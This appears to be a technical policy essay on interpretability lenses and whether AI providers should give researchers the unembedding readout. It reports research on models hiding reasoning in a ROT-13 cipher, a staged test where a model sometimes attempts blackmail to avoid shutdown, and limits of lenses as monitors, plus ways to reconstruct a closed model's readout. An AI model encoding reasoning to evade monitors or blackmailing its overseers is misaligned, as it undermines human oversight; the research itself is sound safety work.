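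The mathematical theory also proves that a direction the lens selects may account for almost none of the variation in the hidden states or for almost all of it. The share was small in Sonnet 4.5, where Gurnee and colleagues took vectors that represent particular concepts and split each into a part built from 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, yet it strongly affected what the model reported. When the researchers used only that part to replace the concept the model was representing with another, the new concept was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they used only the remainder.

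### What fitting it requires

The Jacobian lens needs the unembedding matrix W_U as well as the matrices J_ℓ. Rotating the whole model by Q turns h_ℓ into Qh_ℓ and J_ℓ into QJ_ℓQᵀ, so the lens produces QJ_ℓh_ℓ. Decoding this vector requires the rotated rows of W_U.

For Llama 3.3 70B, each sequence would take 8,192 backward passes. For 1,000 sequences, the backward passes would cover about 1.05 billion token positions, 16 times as many as the tuned lens recipe runs forward. Far fewer sequences may be enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on as few as 10 sequences beat both older lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and more data helped modestly. Outside researchers fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four prompts, in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

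Recorded hidden states can't replace the backward passes. A researcher could fit a regression from layer 40 to the last layer, as Yom Din and colleagues did, but the regression would also capture the effects of whatever tends to accompany a hidden state, while the derivative isolates the effect of changing that state alone. By Stein's lemma, the two would agree if the hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution and the output depended on nothing else. But the hidden states aren't exactly Gaussian, and the output also depends on the hidden states at other positions.

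An interface that let users change hidden states could get around this. A researcher would add a small number to one entry of the layer-40 state at every position, run the remaining layers, and add up the changes in the final hidden states. Dividing that sum by the small number gives one column of the matrix, up to the same harmless constant. For a single layer, ten sequences would take 81,920 runs and return about 172 gigabytes of final hidden states. The method follows from the definition of a derivative, but rounding in 16-bit arithmetic could obscure changes that small.

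### Comparisons with the older lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and a lens scored well if it ranked that concept near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and associations, but substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos.

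The tuned lens did worst of the three lenses. On the question about the color of Mars, it ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the model's depth onward, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The researchers say it tends to "skip ahead" to the output and that, in their experience, it added nothing useful to the other two. On poetry and associations, where the next token was just a newline or a period, it recovered almost none of the concepts.

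Anthropic's team designed both the lens and these tests, and the tests favor what the lens was built to find. The interventions are stronger evidence. On multi-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as deleting the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. In models of three sizes, swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens, though the swaps still often failed. *J-Space* (2026), an independent article on the method, cites a test of whether the same swap could change the answers to different kinds of questions. The swap produced the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

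The comparison also helps explain the tuned lens's early readings. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the lenses gave meaningful words, but the tuned lens still predicted the model's output better than the logit lens did. Nearly all of that advantage came from its bias, and without the bias the two lenses gave almost the same readings. The bias is identical for every prompt, so the tuned lens's predictions at these layers in effect didn't depend on the input. Pythia 6.9B is a different model, but this result adds to the doubt about the common tokens that the tuned lens showed there at layer 1.

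The ranking reverses for predicting the next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was less accurate than even the logit lens through most of the model.

An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. On 60 test prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference in the small model. These results are easier to explain, because Anthropic also found that the logit lens did better on this measure, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to explain because the method averages over later positions. The attempt did not test for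 intermediate concepts, so it does not settle the paper's main claim.

Results on newer open models are more favorable. *J-Space* applied both lenses to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. This is one prompt, but the result agrees with those from the 25 prompts that Zahedi and colleagues tested on the same family of models. An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic reproduced several of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on 25 sequences. The reviewer considered the lens good for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior but less good for confirming them, and thought most of its measured lead over the logit lens came from including later tokens.

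### Reading hidden states without the readout

A linear probe needs only hidden states and labels. It multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means, for example, that the text is in Spanish. Someone has to choose a yes-or-no question and collect labeled examples of both answers. A probe that works shows the information is present in the hidden state, but the model may not use it.

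With enough probes, one can build a whole vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for a different reason: the Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it shows a longer word such as "blackmail" only as "black". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages, averaged the hidden states at the last position, and computed a direction for each word w:

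t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for that word, μ the average over all words, Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and λ a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The word's score is the dot product of t_w with a new hidden state. This method is called the template lens. It uses neither W_U nor gradients, because the link between vectors and words comes from the passages.

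On 126 multi-step prompts, the Jacobian lens did much worse as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens performed about the same. The template lens did slightly worse than the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts and, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer. At the final layer, it put the model's next word in its top ten only 67 percent of the time, and the researchers had to filter out a few words that kept appearing for no apparent reason.

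An interface that exposes only activations would be enough to build one. The method needs a few hundred passages per word. At 300 passages per word, that is 3.8 million hidden states, or about 62 gigabytes for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

If an interface lets users write hidden states into the model, the model can decode them itself. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, inserts a hidden state from one prompt into another prompt that asks about it, and the model answers in ordinary text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe it as an untrained version of their own method. Write access could also provide the logit lens. A researcher would replace the final hidden state, just before the final normalization, with the one from layer 40 and request log-probabilities. The 20 tokens returned would be the logit lens's top 20, and the readout would stay on the provider's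 machines.

An activation oracle is a language model that someone has trained to answer questions about hidden states. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each hidden state v, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program changes the hidden state h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

so that the inserted vector has the same length as the one already there. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the text before or after a hidden state. For Llama 3.3 70B this took 90 hours of H200 GPU time.

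One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, which relied on the logit lens. On a test with hidden instructions in Llama 3.3 70B, the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for a method based on the logit lens. An oracle can give fluent but wrong answers, as it did for nearly four in five of the secret words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the further problem that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden states and answer from that alone. This could not fully explain the result on secret words, because the text never contained them.

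Outsiders would have trouble building such an oracle for a closed model. In these experiments, each oracle began as a copy of the model it would interpret. A different model would need the same width, or an extra step to convert the vectors, just to accept them.

A natural language autoencoder learns to describe hidden states without questions or labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues, one language model describes a hidden state in words and another tries to rebuild it from the description. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the rebuilt vector resemble the original. According to Anthropic's web page *natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve with training.

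Because the score rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, the first model could invent details that the second learns to use, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. They built a related tool for Claude Haiku 4.5 in which the rebuilding step stays fixed while the describing model trains, and they suspect that this tool invents less. Its phrases explain on average 31 percent of the variance in the hidden states after rescaling, considerably less than an autoencoder does.

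### What a list of words adds

With a vocabulary readout, nobody has to guess in advance what the hidden state contains. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested this on a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Llama. They fine-tuned it to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, while still answering in English. They asked it 50 questions, such as what the capital is of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model answered 72 percent correctly.

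The plain logit lens recovered much of the reasoning in English. The probability it gave to the correct translation of each encoded word was highest around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks took the top token at that layer for every position, dropped repeats and tokens with low scores, and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model turn the result into readable text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then graded the text's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. Transcripts from layer 58 received much higher grades than those from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 added little, but dropping the low-scoring tokens helped significantly.

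The same experiment included a method that doesn't use the readout. For a concept such as "Sally Ride", the researchers took the hidden state at the end of her name and subtracted the average hidden state for random words. The model's hidden states were most similar to this vector where the encoded text discussed her, with the clearest signal around layer 20. This method only works for names that someone has thought to check, while the logit lens produced a running transcript.

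ROT-13 is an easy case. The fine-tuning was light and left the unembedding matrix unchanged, which may have preserved the English representations in the middle layers. Fang and Marks warn that a code that emerges during reinforcement learning might not map onto English as neatly as ROT-13 does.

Unexpected words have also been useful in safety tests. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 normally never attempts blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did after Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words. A probe might also have detected the model's suspicion that the scenario was staged, if someone had thought to train one. The researchers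 don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, partly because a well-practiced behavior might bypass the representations that the lens reads.

Other information never shows up in the vocabulary. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 simple tasks on six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf computed a function vector, which is the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Adding this vector to a hidden state can make the model perform the task. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding it worked more than 10 percent of the time, even though the logit lens ranked the right answer in its top ten for fewer than 10 percent of examples at every layer. For capital cities on Llama 3.1 8B, the two figures were 88 and 5.6 percent.

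That gap overstates how badly the lens failed. The lens was applied to the model without the function vector, and it did best at the last layer, where its output is the model's own prediction. The steering score also counted an answer anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens score counted it only in the first.

Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which slightly lowered readability on four of the six models. Averaged over tasks, prompts and layers, the share of examples with the right answer in the top ten fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on those four, for instance from 5.7 to 4.8 percent on Mistral 7B. It fell by 0.1 points on a fifth model and did not change on the sixth. This is weak evidence about the full tuned lens, because the simplified lens's translators could only rescale and shift each entry of the hidden state, not mix entries, and Nadaf trained them to reproduce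 the final hidden state instead of the output probabilities.

Probes, which are small neural networks trained on labeled examples, found the answer in 5 of the 10 difficult cases. For the first letter of a word on Gemma 2 9B, a probe had the right answer in its top ten 91 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the logit lens and 35 percent for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. On the colors of objects, the real probes scored 82 to 88 percent, but the controls did at least as well by learning which colors were common, so the real probes' scores would have been misleading without them.

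The table shows what each method requires from the model under study. "Readout" means the researcher must have the readout, and "labels" includes text written to elicit a known word.

| Method | Read states | Write states | Gradients | Readout | Labels | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Logit lens through write access, with log-probabilities returned | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
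| Tuned lens | Yes | No | Through the readout only | Yes | No | A translator per layer |
| Jacobian lens | Yes | No | Through the later layers, for fitting | Yes, for reading | No | No |
| Jacobian lens with ready-made matrices | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Template lens | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | A direction per word |
| Linear probe | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | A classifier per question |
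| Patchscopes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Activation oracle | Yes | No | No | No | For part of the training | A fine-tuned copy of the model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Yes | No | No | No | No | Two language models |

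## Three ways a provider can supply the readout

A provider that already returns hidden states can make the lenses usable by sending the readout's parameters, by applying them on its own machines and returning words, or by publishing lenses it has fitted in advance. These options differ in how much data must be transferred, what a researcher can decode, and how much of the model an outsider could reconstruct. The public tools described below all work with open-weight models, so for closed models they are only designs a provider could copy.

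### Sending the parameters

The provider sends the unembedding matrix W_U and the learned scale of the final normalization, or their product M, once for each model version. For Llama 3.3 70B this is 2.1 gigabytes of data, about the same size as the hidden states for 1,600 tokens. The researcher can then run the logit lens and train a tuned lens locally. A Jacobian lens would still require derivatives or ready-made matrices.

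With M, the researcher can decode any vector of the right length, including vectors that the model never produces. A useful example is the difference between the hidden states for two prompts. In the toy model with a scale of (1, 1), the top word is "the" for the state (3, 4) and "dog" for the state (1, 4). The difference between these states is (2, 0), which has logits of 1.41 for "cat", 0.99 for "the" and 0 for "dog". The states therefore differ mostly in the direction of "cat", although "cat" is not the top word for either state.

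The researcher can also decode directions learned from data, such as the weights of a linear probe or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks hidden states into simpler parts). The resulting words may suggest what a direction represents.

If the interface accepts edited hidden states, individual rows are useful too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues replace one concept with another using the lens's vectors for two words. They calculate how much of each vector the hidden state contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. For the logit lens in the toy model, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the exchange turns the hidden state (3, 4) into (4, 3). The calculation uses the vectors themselves, so a list of top words would not be enough.

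This option discloses the model's width, vocabulary size and whole output matrix, as well as the input matrix if the model shares its embeddings. A provider could hide the coordinate system its weight files use by rotating the hidden states and M together, but the lengths of M's rows and the angles between them would still be visible.

Petals, a service that spreads a large open model over many users' computers, already divides the work this way. The user's computer sends token embeddings to the servers and gets back final hidden states, which it can turn into token probabilities (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). Petals can also return hidden states from earlier layers, so a user with the readout could apply the logit lens to them.

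### Tools that stop at the hidden states

Current software for extracting hidden states is mostly designed for users who have the rest of the model. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documents a feature that saves a file for each request with the token IDs and the hidden states from the chosen layers. The file contains neither W_U nor the normalization scale. Users can request the last layer's state, but vLLM saves it before the final normalization, so they have to apply that step themselves. By default the feature covers only prompt tokens, though an option now adds generated tokens.

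The developers built this feature mainly for training small "draft" models, which speed up a large model by guessing its next few tokens. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms gives the example of Qwen3-8B, an open model with a width of 4,096. For a text of about 8,000 tokens, four layers of hidden states take up 268 megabytes, which Schmitt-Ulms considers impractical to return in the response itself. vLLM therefore writes them to a file and returns the file's location.

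vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, does put the hidden states in the response, after compressing them without loss. Cooney, in *vLLM-lens*, presents it as a tool for probes, activation oracles and steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the model's behavior. None of these needs the readout, which may explain why the description of version 1.1.0 includes no step for decoding states into words. Someone who runs the plugin has downloaded the model's weights and can take the readout from them. Someone who receives only its output can't.

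ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares vLLM's feature with another capture tool, DMI, on Qwen3-4B. vLLM's feature saves 37 hidden-state tensors per request. DMI captures roughly 438 tensors each time the model runs, including the inputs and outputs of the normalization steps and the final logits, and produces about 13 times as much data per token. Final hidden states and full logits are enough to recover M by regression, so a provider that gave outsiders DMI's complete output would disclose the readout without sending it directly.

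### Running the readout on the provider's machines

A provider can instead keep the parameters and let researchers send it code to run. NNsight, an extension of the programming library PyTorch, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service for research, do this for open models. To apply the logit lens at layer 40, for example, the researcher's code takes that layer's hidden state, applies the final normalization and W_U, and keeps the 20 highest scores.

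1. NNsight does not run the code immediately. It records the operations as an intervention graph, which shows where each operation gets its input.
2. The graph marks the points where the code reads a value from the model or writes a changed value back. The logit lens only has to read.
3. NNsight sends the graph and the prompt to NDIF, which keeps the model loaded on its GPUs.
4. NDIF runs the prompt through the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the marked points.
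5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving, in this case 20 tokens and their scores at each position.

The hidden states stay on NDIF's machines. NNsight also supports gradients and training loops, so a researcher could in principle fit a Jacobian lens or train a tuned lens on those machines, without the 86-terabyte transfer that the full tuned lens recipe would otherwise require.

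Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF, which takes this approach, with Petals over a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. The two services took similar amounts of time to run a model normally and return its final hidden states. When the experiment changed hidden states partway through, NDIF was much faster because it made the change and computed the result on the server, while Petals had to send the states to the user's computer and back.

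The difference in traffic is also large for a lens. The table assumes two bytes per value and four bytes per token ID or rank.

| Result for Llama 3.3 70B, at all 80 layers | Per token position | Prompt of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 20.5 MB | 20.5 GB |
| Hidden states | 1.31 MB | 1.31 GB |
| Top 20 tokens with scores | 9.6 KB | 9.6 MB |
| Rank of one chosen word | 320 bytes | 320 KB |
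| Difference between two words' logits | 160 bytes | 160 KB |

At 60 megabytes per second, the hidden states for the longer prompt would take about 22 seconds to arrive, and the lists of top tokens would take less than a fifth of a second. Full logits would take the longest, because the vocabulary has almost 16 times as many entries as the hidden state. To send either top tokens or logits, the provider has to compute the readout. Doing this for every layer takes somewhat more computation than running the model, so a provider might prefer to offer a selection of layers.

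NDIF keeps costs down by letting many researchers share one loaded copy of a model. This is possible because an intervention graph contains a known set of operations, and the server keeps each user's operations separate. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, instead runs arbitrary code from the company's researchers. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this makes sharing unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model.

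Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability platform, offers a simpler hosted readout that shows the Jacobian lens's top words at each token of a visitor's prompt. It runs on interp-engine, which Lin (2026) presented in *Introducing* on August 31. Interp-engine builds on vLLM but can read and write at 34 kinds of location inside a model. In a test on DeepSeek V4 Flash, it completed a Jacobian lens run about seven times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library, with the same outputs. Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, from November 2026, confirms that the site's models run on interp-engine and advertises free tools that need no setup or GPU. Since software built on vLLM already decodes the states, the gap in vLLM's own feature is not due to a technical obstacle.

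NDIF and Neuronpedia don't have to keep the parameters secret, because their models are open. NDIF gives its users a copy of the parameters, which protects the shared model from changes. But a user who can save any value could save that copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt their system while keeping parameters secret, and encourage them to do so. A company that did would have to control which values leave its machines.

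### What a decoding service gives away

Suppose the service accepts any vector and returns its logits for the whole vocabulary. A user can then read off M one column at a time. The user sends a vector that has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. Its root mean square is 1/√d, so RMSNorm turns the 1 into √d (before the learned scale), and the logit for token t is

logit(t) = √d · M(t, i)

Dividing the logits returned for the i-th unit vector by √d gives column i of M. In the toy model with scale (2, 0.5), the vector (1, 0) returns 2.83 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 1.98 for "the", which become 2, 0 and 1.4 after dividing by √2. The vector (0, 1) gives 0, 0.5 and 0.35 after the same division. The two columns form the complete readout, with rows (2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (1.4, 0.35). The user needs no prompt or regression. For Llama 3.3 70B, the procedure takes 8,192 requests and returns 2.1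 gigabytes of logits, the same size as the matrix.

A service that decodes only the model's own hidden states reveals less, because the user chooses a prompt and a layer but not the vector. How much less depends on what else the service returns. If it also returns the hidden states and the full logits, each position supplies 80 pairs of a known vector and its logits. About 103 positions would supply 8,192 pairs, which is enough for the regression in principle, though rounding and the similarity of states at neighboring layers would increase the number of positions needed. A paragraph or two of text might reveal as much as the 8,192 chosen vectors.

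Returning only the top 20 log-probabilities makes reconstruction much slower. If the service decodes all 80 layers and also returns their hidden states, each position gives 1,520 equations, 19 per layer. Solving for the 1.05 billion unknowns would then take at least 690,000 positions, and more if the lists cover the vocabulary unevenly. That minimum is only about 1 percent of the text in the tuned lens recipe, so a researcher who collected hidden states and top-token lists at the recipe's scale might also recover many rows.

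| The service decodes | Hidden states returned | Scores returned | What a user can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vector | Yes or no | All | M, from 8,192 requests |
| Any vector | Yes or no | Top 20 | M, from at least 55 million requests |
| The model's own states | Yes | All | M, from 103 positions or somewhat more |
| The model's own states | Yes | Top 20 at 80 layers | Rows of the tokens that appear often enough, and at best M from 690,000 positions |
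| The model's own states | No | All | W_U up to an unknown linear map |
| The model's own states | No | Top 20 | Scattered relations between tokens' scores |

These figures come from the readout formula, not from experiments. They suggest that a provider worried about W_U should consider the scores it returns as carefully as the vectors it accepts.

A provider that allows steering can also accidentally let users decode arbitrary vectors. If a user knows the final hidden state h and can add a vector to it, adding v − h makes the model decode v. This would be possible if a company offered outsiders a tool like vLLM-Lens, allowed steering at the last layer, and returned full logits.

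Limiting the service to the model's own states also rules out some research. The provider could still let users name two prompts, then decode the difference between their hidden states on the server. Learned directions are harder to allow, since a user who chooses a probe's training labels has some control over the resulting vector.

### Publishing fitted lenses

A provider can also fit the tuned lens itself and publish the result, so researchers don't have to train their own. The documentation for *Tuned Lens*, the standard software, lists one component that loads lenses from an online hub or a local disk and another that converts hidden states to logits. For a closed model, outsiders would lack the parameters the second component needs, so they couldn't get words from the lens files alone.

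Jacobian lens files have the same limitation. Anthropic's reference code, *jacobian-lens*, comes without model weights, and its examples first download a complete open model. According to *jspace lenses*, a collection of files for five open models, using a lens for Gemma requires Gemma itself. By July 2026, Neuronpedia had files for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and invited contributions for larger ones. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, 80 Jacobian matrices at two bytes per number would take up 10.7 gigabytes, the same as a set of full translators.

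A provider could multiply the matrices together beforehand and publish a file that works without the readout. For the Jacobian lens at layer ℓ, the file would contain MJ_ℓ, which has one row per token. In the toy example from the previous section, M has a scale of (1, 1) and J has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.25). Their product has the rows (1, 0.5) for "cat", (0, 0.25) for "dog" and (0.7, 0.525) for "the". Applied to the state (3, 4), it gives 5, 1 and 4.2, which ranks the tokens in the same order as the complete lens. To get probabilities, the researcher would also need the root mean square of J_ℓh_ℓ, which the provider could return as one extra number per state.

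Each combined matrix is as large as W_U, so a full set for 80 layers would take up 168 gigabytes. Limiting the set to 10,000 common words would reduce this to 13 gigabytes. A combined matrix for a middle layer reveals M only up to the unknown J_ℓ. At the layer where the derivatives end, however, J_ℓ is the identity, so the combined matrix would be M. To protect the readout, the provider would have to leave out the last few layers, where J_ℓ is close to the identity.

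The template lens needs no readout. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template-lens file for the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The file is about 8.6 gigabytes and has directions for 13,174 words and phrases, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand", at each of 64 layers. Template-lens files are the only existing lens files that would give words through an activation-only interface without a change to their format.

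### What a lens file has to record

A lens fitted to one version of a model can give plausible but wrong words on another, so its file has to identify the model exactly. *jspace lenses* lists the revision code of each model's weights and the number of prompts used for fitting, which ranges from 75 to 100. The files in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* store the Jacobian matrices, the layers they belong to and the model's width, but not W_U. They also store the model's name, the dataset, the number of prompts, the layer where the derivatives end and the fitting program's settings.

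The settings matter because lenses with similar names can come from different calculations. The same collection includes "R-lenses", which use the same forward pass as the Jacobian lens but compute derivatives differently to try to get cleaner readings from early layers. In October 2026, Neuronpedia announced another version, the "J++ Lens", on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

Layer numbering causes errors that are hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that its developer needed several attempts to match a published lens. In the reference code, layer ℓ means the hidden state that leaves that layer, so reading the state that enters it gives the neighboring layer's matrix. The result still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published lens, and the words it produced looked sensible.

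The corrected code reached 0.998. Two lenses fitted to different samples of 25 prompts from the same model agreed at 0.987, so 0.96 was too low to be sampling noise, but a user would need that comparison figure to know this. A raw similarity score can also overstate how similar two lenses are, because part of every Jacobian comes from the running sum, which carries the hidden state forward unchanged. Even a model with random weights scored 0.51 against the trained one. Removing that part reduced its score to 0.008.

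A single quality score for the whole lens would hide differences between layers. *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, the page for a planned set of lenses, warns that early layers may not have settled even after 1,000 prompts, while late layers settle tightly. Its developer plans to state which layers have passed a check and which are provisional. Gurnee and colleagues got good results from only 10 prompts, but their test accepted a concept found at any layer, so a lens could pass it with poor early layers.

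The right test also depends on the kind of lens. For a tuned lens, the provider can report how far its predictions at each layer diverge from the model's output, on text kept out of training. A Jacobian lens isn't meant to predict the next token, so it is better to measure the share of known intermediate concepts that appear among its top words at each layer. An outsider with a closed model's lens file but no readout couldn't run either test, so the provider would have to publish the results with the file.

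### Published readings for Claude

Anthropic has published Jacobian lens readings for Claude but not the lens that produced them. For prompts that Anthropic selected, the interactive figures in Gurnee and colleagues' paper let a reader see the top words at a given token and layer, and follow how a chosen word's rank changes through the model. The figures show 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered on a scale from 0 to 100, so they don't reveal how many layers Claude has.

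Anthropic released the code for the method and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration that uses open-weight models. Outsiders don't have Claude's Jacobian matrices or its W_U. They can examine the published readings and repeat the method on Qwen or Llama, but they can't check what the lens would show on a new prompt to Claude. A version of the same page that accepted new prompts would allow that check, and Anthropic could run it without releasing any of the matrices.

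## Whether providers should supply the readout, and to whom

A provider that returns hidden states already lets outsiders study part of its model's internals. Supplying the readout too is a smaller step, and outsiders need it to use the logit lens or the tuned lens as designed. Whether a provider should supply it depends on what else its interface returns and who uses that interface. An anonymous customer poses different risks from an assessor who works in the company's offices.

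### What researchers gain

Without the readout, researchers can still train probes, but they can't easily look for things nobody thought to label, and looking for those things is one of the main reasons to look inside a model.

Outsiders have done little of this work on closed models. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 papers on AI safety, 25 of them about interpretability. Fourteen of the 25 studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine studied open models, and two combined several kinds of access. None relied on a provider's interface alone. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said the access they could get often determined which projects they pursued.

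The readout would remove only part of that obstacle. One interviewee thought interpretability research needed full access to the model's code, at least at that time. Many methods require gradients or the ability to change hidden states while the model runs, and a readout provides neither.

Another argument for supplying the readout is that it is small. It makes up only 1.5 percent of the parameters in Llama 3.3 70B, so the provider would keep most of the model. But a small part can still be sensitive, so the argument depends on what the readout discloses.

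An official readout would also make results easier to compare. If a provider supplied only hidden states and some log-probabilities, each team would have to reconstruct its own readout, and two teams might disagree about the top word at layer 40 only because their reconstructions differed. Missing information about models has already caused similar problems. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behavior to training with human feedback and learned after publication that the model had probably not received that training. In another case, researchers left out a comparison between two OpenAI model families because they couldn't tell whether both started from the same base model.

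Everyone who uses an official lens inherits its errors, and the company under study chooses how to build it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company selects. A provider could address this concern by supplying the readout along with its official lens, so that outsiders could fit their own lens and compare the two.

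### What the readout discloses beyond the hidden states

Companies worry that deeper access will expose a model's design. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out a model's width, as Carlini's team did with OpenAI's models. But an interface that returns hidden states already discloses the width, which is the number of entries in each vector. If users can request any layer, they also know how many layers there are.

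Beyond the hidden states, the readout reveals the size of the vocabulary and a row of numbers for each token. The lengths of the rows and the angles between them show which tokens the model treats as similar. They could also hint at the training data, because a token that rarely appeared in training may have an unusual row. This information is probably of modest value to a competitor, because any developer gets a similar matrix from training its own model, and the matrices of open models are public.

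How much new information the readout gives a user depends on the interface. If the interface already returns full logits, or layer 0 hidden states from a model with shared input and output embeddings, the user can work out nearly all of the readout from those.

The more serious concern is distillation, training a new model to imitate an existing one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists distillation as a way to steal a model even through ordinary queries. It cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to distill OpenAI's models.

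The readout could help someone train a copy of the model because it turns every final hidden state into a complete set of probabilities. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a user of a model with Llama's vocabulary could calculate about 128 million log-probabilities, compared with 20,000 from an interface that returns the top 20 at each position, which would give the copy much more to learn from. However, someone who has the hidden states could also train a copy to reproduce them directly, so returning the hidden states creates much of the risk even without the readout.

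A provider could reduce the added risk by withholding the final hidden state. It would probably have to withhold the hidden states of the last several layers too, since applying the logit lens to them gives nearly the model's real output. It could also limit how much text each user can process. Such a limit would hardly affect a logit lens study of a few hundred prompts, but it could prevent a researcher from training a tuned lens, which takes tens of millions of tokens. The provider would then have to train the translators itself.

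Supplying the readout would give away only a small part of the model. Someone with only the readout of Llama 3.3 70B would still lack the layers, which hold about 97 percent of the parameters. By Hurel and colleagues' definitions, the readout alone seems to deserve a lower risk rating for model theft than the high rating they give to read access to model internals. They rate a risk as high when an attack would be significantly harder without the access. Their category covers reading weights as well as activations, and the first threat they list under it is the direct theft of weights.

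*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a case where part of a model was withheld as a safeguard. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either couldn't get any text from it or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. Shevlane concludes that a developer can't separate good uses from bad ones by choosing which pieces of information to release.

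Withholding a closed model's unembedding matrix would be more effective than withholding DialoGPT's code, because nobody can download a substitute for the matrix, at least if the interface returns no scores or text. If the interface does return them, withholding the matrix has the same problem as withholding DialoGPT's code, since a determined user can reconstruct much of the readout while a researcher with less time or money goes without it.

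Shevlane also points out that a developer can't take back information after releasing it, and that recipients can pass it on. This is a good reason to prefer a hosted lens for users the provider doesn't know. It matters less for the readout of a retired model version, since users can no longer request new hidden states to decode with it.

### Engineering time and unreliable readings

Giving outsiders access takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may not have staff experienced in setting up the necessary safeguards, and that any they do have may be busy. They suggest following shared standards, which would shorten negotiations, and appointing one person to coordinate with evaluators.

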